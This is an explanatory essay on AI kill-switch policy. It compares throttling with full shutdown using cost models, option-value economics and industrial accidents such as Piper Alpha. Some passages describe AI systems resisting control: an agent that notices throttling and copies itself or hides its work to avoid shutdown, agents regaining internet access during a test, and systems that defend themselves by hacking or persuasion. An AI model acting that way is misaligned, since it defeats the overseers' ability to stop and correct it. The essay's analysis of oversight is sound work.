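The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut a model down, but would leave most milder measures optional. The case for making those measures standard consists of five claims:

- **Earlier action.** People intervene sooner if intervening costs little.
- **Reversal.** Operators can undo a small step that proves mistaken.
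- **Continuity.** Hospitals, banks and other customers keep the services they depend on.
- **Evidence.** Investigators can go on observing a system that runs under restrictions.
- **Practice.** Staff take small steps often, so they know that those steps work.

### When to throttle and when to stop

Suppose a company suspects that its AI system is about to cause harm worth 1,000 units, and let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct. The company can do one of three things:

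- Doing nothing costs 1,000p on average.
- A full stop costs 100 in lost service and averts all the harm.
- Throttling costs 5 and averts 60% of the harm, so it costs 5 + 400p on average.

If a full stop is the only control, the company should use it once the chance of harm, p, is above 10%, where 1,000p exceeds 100. If it can also throttle, it should start throttling once p is above 0.83%, where 5 + 400p falls below 1,000p, and move to a full stop only once p is above 23.75%, where 5 + 400p exceeds 100.

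With the extra control, a company therefore acts sooner but shuts the system down later. At a 20% chance of harm, a company with only one switch shuts the system down, for a loss of 100, while a company that can throttle runs it slowly, for an average loss of 85. The second company does better on average, but if the danger is real, it suffers 400 units of harm that a full stop would have prevented.

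The advantage also depends on how much harm throttling averts. If the harm spreads so fast that throttling averts only 10%, the two thresholds nearly meet:

| | Throttling averts 60% | Throttling averts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle above this chance of harm | 0.83% | 5% |
| Stop fully above this chance | 23.75% | 10.6% |
| Average saving from being able to throttle, at a 10% chance | 55 | 5 |

A throttle that averted 5% or less would never be the best choice. Overestimating how much a throttle averts also raises costs. If a company believes that throttling averts 60% when it averts only 10%, it will throttle at a 20% chance of harm, and its average cost will be 185 instead of 100.

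Acting on slight suspicions also means acting needlessly most of the time. At a 1% chance of harm, the company throttles 100 times for each real danger, spending 500 to avert 600. That small gain disappears if staff can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and monitoring is not yet that good. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reports a test in which Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them every time.

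### The value of keeping options open

The claim about reversal has a basis in economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

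Suppose that clearing a forest for farmland is worth 100 for certain. Preserving it will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability, which is 90 on average. A planner who has to decide today will clear the forest. A planner who can wait and find out will keep it if it is worth 160 and clear it if it is worth 20, for an average of 130. The difference of 30 is called the option value. In a simplified form of the expression that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives, with V for the value of preserving the forest and D for the value of developing it:

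option value = E[max(V, D)] − max(E[V], E[D])

E again stands for expected value. The option value is never negative, because a planner who knows V can always do at least as well as one who has to guess. Waiting is worthwhile here if the loss from waiting is less than 30. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that waiting gains nothing if the planner learns nothing from it.

The same reasoning improves the case for throttling. Suppose the chance of harm is 20% and an hour's investigation would show whether the danger is real. The company throttles the system for that hour, during which a real danger does 40 units of harm, and then stops it fully if the danger is real. The average loss is 5 + 0.2 × (40 + 100), or 33, compared with 100 for an immediate full stop. But if a real danger does 400 units of harm within the hour, the average loss is 5 + 0.2 × (400 + 100), or 105, and the company should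 stop the system before investigating.

A mild step, however, is not always easier to reverse than a full stop. A company can pause an internal test completely for an hour and lose only that hour. Anthropic reversed its full withdrawal of Fable 5 after 19 days. The harm from waiting, on the other hand, may be irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate change: a government can't recover the money it spends on controlling emissions, but it also can't reverse the warming that occurs while it waits. Letting a suspect AI agent keep running, even slowly, risks a data theft that can't be undone. Option value favors the action that leaves the most choices open, and for an internal test that is usually a complete pause.

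Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered all-or-nothing choices, whereas a graduated control offers many levels. Some later economists concluded that the preference for flexibility often does not hold when people can choose how much to do. But in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argued that it holds widely, with two exceptions they thought unlikely to matter in practice.

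The other result comes from Hanemann (1985), who pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive whatever the planner decided. With a suspect AI system, it may not, because nobody can watch what the system does next once the company shuts it down. That is a reason to run it under restrictions for a while, if the company can contain it.

### Evidence and dependent services

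A sudden power cut erases a computer's working memory, including any programs that an agent had running there. Isolating the computer instead preserves that memory for investigators. But a company can also preserve evidence through a full stop if a separate system has been keeping records, so good records matter more for preserving evidence than the number of steps before shutdown. After the break-in at Hugging Face, researchers could study the agents' reasoning because OpenAI had stored it. Max Hemingway, who writes about the design of company computer systems, recommends records that nobody can alter and a way to quarantine an agent (Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*).

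The claim about continuity is strongest for models that many organisations use. McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Partial measures don't remove that need. If throttling makes a hospital's program answer in two minutes instead of two seconds, doctors may find it as useless as one that is off. But a customer with a working backup may hardly notice a full shutdown.

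### Why operators hesitate

Industrial accidents provide the best evidence on whether people act sooner when acting has minor consequences. The Energy Institute's *Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing note from a professional body for the energy industry, lists reasons why operators hesitate to press an emergency shutdown button. They fear punishment or ridicule, they can't tell whether a vapour is steam or smoke, or they assume somebody else is dealing with it. Offshore workers jokingly called theirs the "P45 button", after the form British employees receive when they leave a job.

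At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a fire that killed 167 people. Oil from two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, flowed back through a damaged valve and fed the fire, which burned beneath high-pressure gas pipes until they burst. Tartan began to shut down oil production only at about 10:40, and Claymore at about 11:00. Their crews could see the fire but did not feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. They had also lost contact with the burning platform. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, conclude that closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. The first gas pipe burst after about 20 minutes, so the crews would have had to act before then to prevent it.

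On 20 April 2010, gas alarms sounded on the bridge of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, but nobody shut down the engines, which could ignite the gas. The rig exploded, and eleven people died. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the bridge crew had no training or procedures on when to shut down the engines. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engines. The crew had also silenced some gas detectors so that false alarms would not wake people.

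After the explosions, Christopher Pleasant, who supervised the underwater equipment, wanted to activate the emergency disconnect system, which should have sealed the well and released the rig from it. According to WWL-TV, he testified that the captain told him, "Calm down, we're not EDS'ing." Salon's *Workers describe failures on Gulf oil rig* (2010) reports that the wait for approval may have wasted critical seconds. When Pleasant tried the system, it failed, and he concluded that the signal had never left the control panel. The fire may already have made the system useless, so shutting down the engines before the first explosion was probably the better opportunity.

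Written authority to order a shutdown does not by itself ensure that people will use it. H2tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated* describes a plant whose operators had clear written permission to order an emergency shutdown without asking anyone. One operator still did not order a shutdown before an explosion, because investigations of earlier shutdowns had undermined that permission. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped work.

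A study of a water company offers more direct support for interventions that are easy to make. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, report on three months of fieldwork in which one researcher accompanied six maintenance crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to a better-equipped crew. They saw this as finding the best way to finish the job, not as a safety decision. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to do it, because the next crew would face the same procedure. The study is small, and postponing a pipe repair is much less serious than shutting down a refinery. Even so, the study suggests that a company will get more interventions by giving staff an easy alternative than by telling them to be brave.

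However, adding a milder control can make operators less likely to order a full stop. In the earlier example of the company that can throttle its AI system, the operator might expect blame for any full stop and count it as a further loss of 150. If a full stop is the only control, the blame raises the chance of harm at which the operator orders one from 10% to 25%. If throttling is also available and brings no blame, that threshold rises from 23.75% to above 61%. A company that adds milder controls therefore has more reason to protect staff who order a full stop.

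### The case for one decisive stop

Supporters of a single stop can argue that it is faster to use, because the operator only has to decide whether to press one button. With six options, the operator must also work out what is happening and choose a response that fits, as Knight Capital's staff were trying to do while the firm's losses grew.

A single stop is also simpler to build, explain and check. Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it (Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*). This is like the chip licences that researchers proposed in 2024, but with much more frequent renewals, and it is even more exposed to a breakdown in the licensing service. Its advantage is that nobody would have to find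 the dangerous system first.

A partial measure may also warn the system. Unlike a refinery pump, a capable AI agent might notice that it had been slowed or had lost access to a tool. If it had a reason to avoid shutdown, it could use the remaining time to copy itself or hide its work. Nobody has shown a system doing all of this in response to throttling. But OpenAI's partial repair in July 2026 kept its agents off the internet for only about a day after testing resumed. If staff had ended the whole test instead, these agents would have had no chance to get back online.

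Half-measures can be dangerous because each partial repair can seem like a reason to put off a full stop. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012, an operator found a leak in a pipe carrying oil at 338°C. According to the Energy Institute, another operator suggested shutting the unit down, but staff at the scene rejected the idea and began stripping insulation from the pipe to repair it. The leak ignited. Nobody died, but the smoke affected 15,000 people.

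ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to limit the development of very powerful AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* for the ability to stop AI systems quickly at three levels. A company's staff could stop its own models, a regulator could stop several companies at once, and national leaders could agree to stop all systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The group writes that "every second counts". It proposes a set of procedures rather than a physical switch, and wants regular drills, with penalties for companies that do not take part.

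Some people use similar words for a different proposal. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world needs an "off-switch". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he means the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict the development, deployment and spread of the most powerful general systems, if governments decide to. Countries would need ways to verify and enforce an agreement to do this. This off-switch would let governments stop companies from building more powerful models, but it would not necessarily stop a model that was misbehaving today. Emergency stops at every company, even excellent ones, would not give governments this capability.

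The arguments for a single stop are strongest when harm would happen quickly, the system might react, or stopping would cause little disruption. They are weaker for a model that many services depend on, because the first mistaken shutdown could do serious damage and make people reluctant to order another.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

British Foreign Office officials asked the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that can make any system hard to stop, leaving aside whether the system would want to resist. The last column of the table adds what each property implies for the choice of controls.

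| Property | What it means | Control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains influence faster than people can react | An automatic stop |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or its harmful aims until late | Better monitoring, and cheap precautions on weak evidence |
| Robustness | It runs in many places and has no single point of failure | Many stops at the same moment |
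| Dependence | Removing it would hurt people, who therefore oppose its removal | Backups and partial measures |
| Defence | It can deter or resist attempts to stop it, for instance by hacking or persuasion | A stop without warning that the system cannot reach |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | An early and complete stop |

A system with enough of any one of these properties is very hard to stop. Developers create some of them deliberately. For example, software engineers try to keep a service running even if somebody pulls out a power cable, which is good for customers but also makes the service harder to shut down.

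Sourbut expected dependence to cause the earliest problems, and thought that emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic reliance. The protests over GPT-4o fit that prediction. He was doubtful about emergency measures against the other properties. He wrote that faster shutdown mechanisms might help slightly with rapidity, but that the most reliable protection is to avoid building systems that people can't unplug.

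### Whether "switch" is the right word

Some researchers think the term "kill switch" is misleading. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is "reductive" to boil such a complex web of technologies down to one switch. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Hemingway (2026) also finds the term misleading in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*

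Michael Vermeer of RAND, who had examined worldwide measures against a rogue system, gave a more mixed answer. He called a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but thought a global one almost impossible. That distinction explains much of the disagreement. "Switch" is a reasonable word for OpenAI's control over a test on its own computers, but a poor one for recovering copies of a model from unknown places.

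The name "kill switch" can also hide how similar the rival proposals are. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a graduated control called Agent Kill Switch. According to Scribner, its operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account.

Worse, the word implies that the work ends once the switch exists. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "not aligned" with using one, even where it would be easy to build. Kahana said that without policies written in advance, companies "have no prayer".

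### What engineers prefer

Advocates of graduated controls can cite the shutdown levels on oil platforms and the speed limits on industrial robots. But the same industries require a complete stop, such as the red button on a machine or the manual bypass on a Norwegian platform, and nobody has to try a milder control first.

Engineers therefore prefer graduated controls mainly for ordinary faults, where they want the smallest response that works. For emergencies, they want a complete stop that is available from the start and doesn't depend on the milder controls. They also try to work out beforehand whether that stop would leave the equipment in a safe state.

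Some experienced operators shut everything down even when a partial stop is available. The Energy Institute describes a shift manager at a plant that had storage tanks between its units. When equipment failed in one area, he twice shut down the whole plant, although he could have used the tanks to keep production going. Partial running would have put the operators in an unfamiliar situation while they were trying to fix the original fault. An AI company that disables one tool or diverts some users to an older model may create the same difficulty for its staff.

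Hemingway came to a similar conclusion for software after testing four controls on AI agents: a hard stop from outside the agent, a spending limit, a pause until a person approves the next step, and a "pattern breaker" that interrupts an agent stuck in a loop. He recommends using them in layers, so the milder controls supplement the hard stop. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action, but they also accept that an extensive incident may justify a broader one.

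### Shutdown drills

If staff handle most problems by throttling, that practice will show them that the throttle works, but they will rarely use the full stop and may not notice that it is broken. By the formula used earlier for pressure sensors, a shutdown mechanism that develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average would be out of order about 5% of the time if staff tested it every year, and about 2.5% of the time if they tested it every six months.

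ControlAI proposes a drill in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months. That is ten minutes a year, or about 0.002% of the time, although restarting the services could take longer. Stopping everything at once would reveal problems that separate tests would miss. For example, a bank that relies on one AI company as the backup for another might discover that it had lost both. For the same reason, the first drill could do real harm, so companies would need to test their own services and warn customers beforehand.

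A scheduled drill tests the equipment but not the decision to use it, because everyone already knows they have to stop. The Energy Institute recommends that companies also rehearse the decision, give examples of situations that call for a shutdown, and accept that staff will sometimes make costly mistakes on the side of safety. It describes two offshore workers whose vice president praised them for delaying a start-up by 12 hours to fix a leaking plug.

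The evidence that such training prevents accidents is weak. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises. But they report that researchers have not found that wider crew-training programmes improve safety, in aviation or elsewhere.

The evidence for testing equipment at full scale is stronger. During the Piper Alpha fire, the support vessel *Tharos* was nearby with powerful water cannons. When its crew started the firefighting system, the demand for electricity caused an almost complete power failure. After the power returned, the crew opened so many cannons that the water pressure fell too low to open a valve on the pump. According to Macleod and Richardson, nobody had tested the vessel's safety systems in such extreme conditions.
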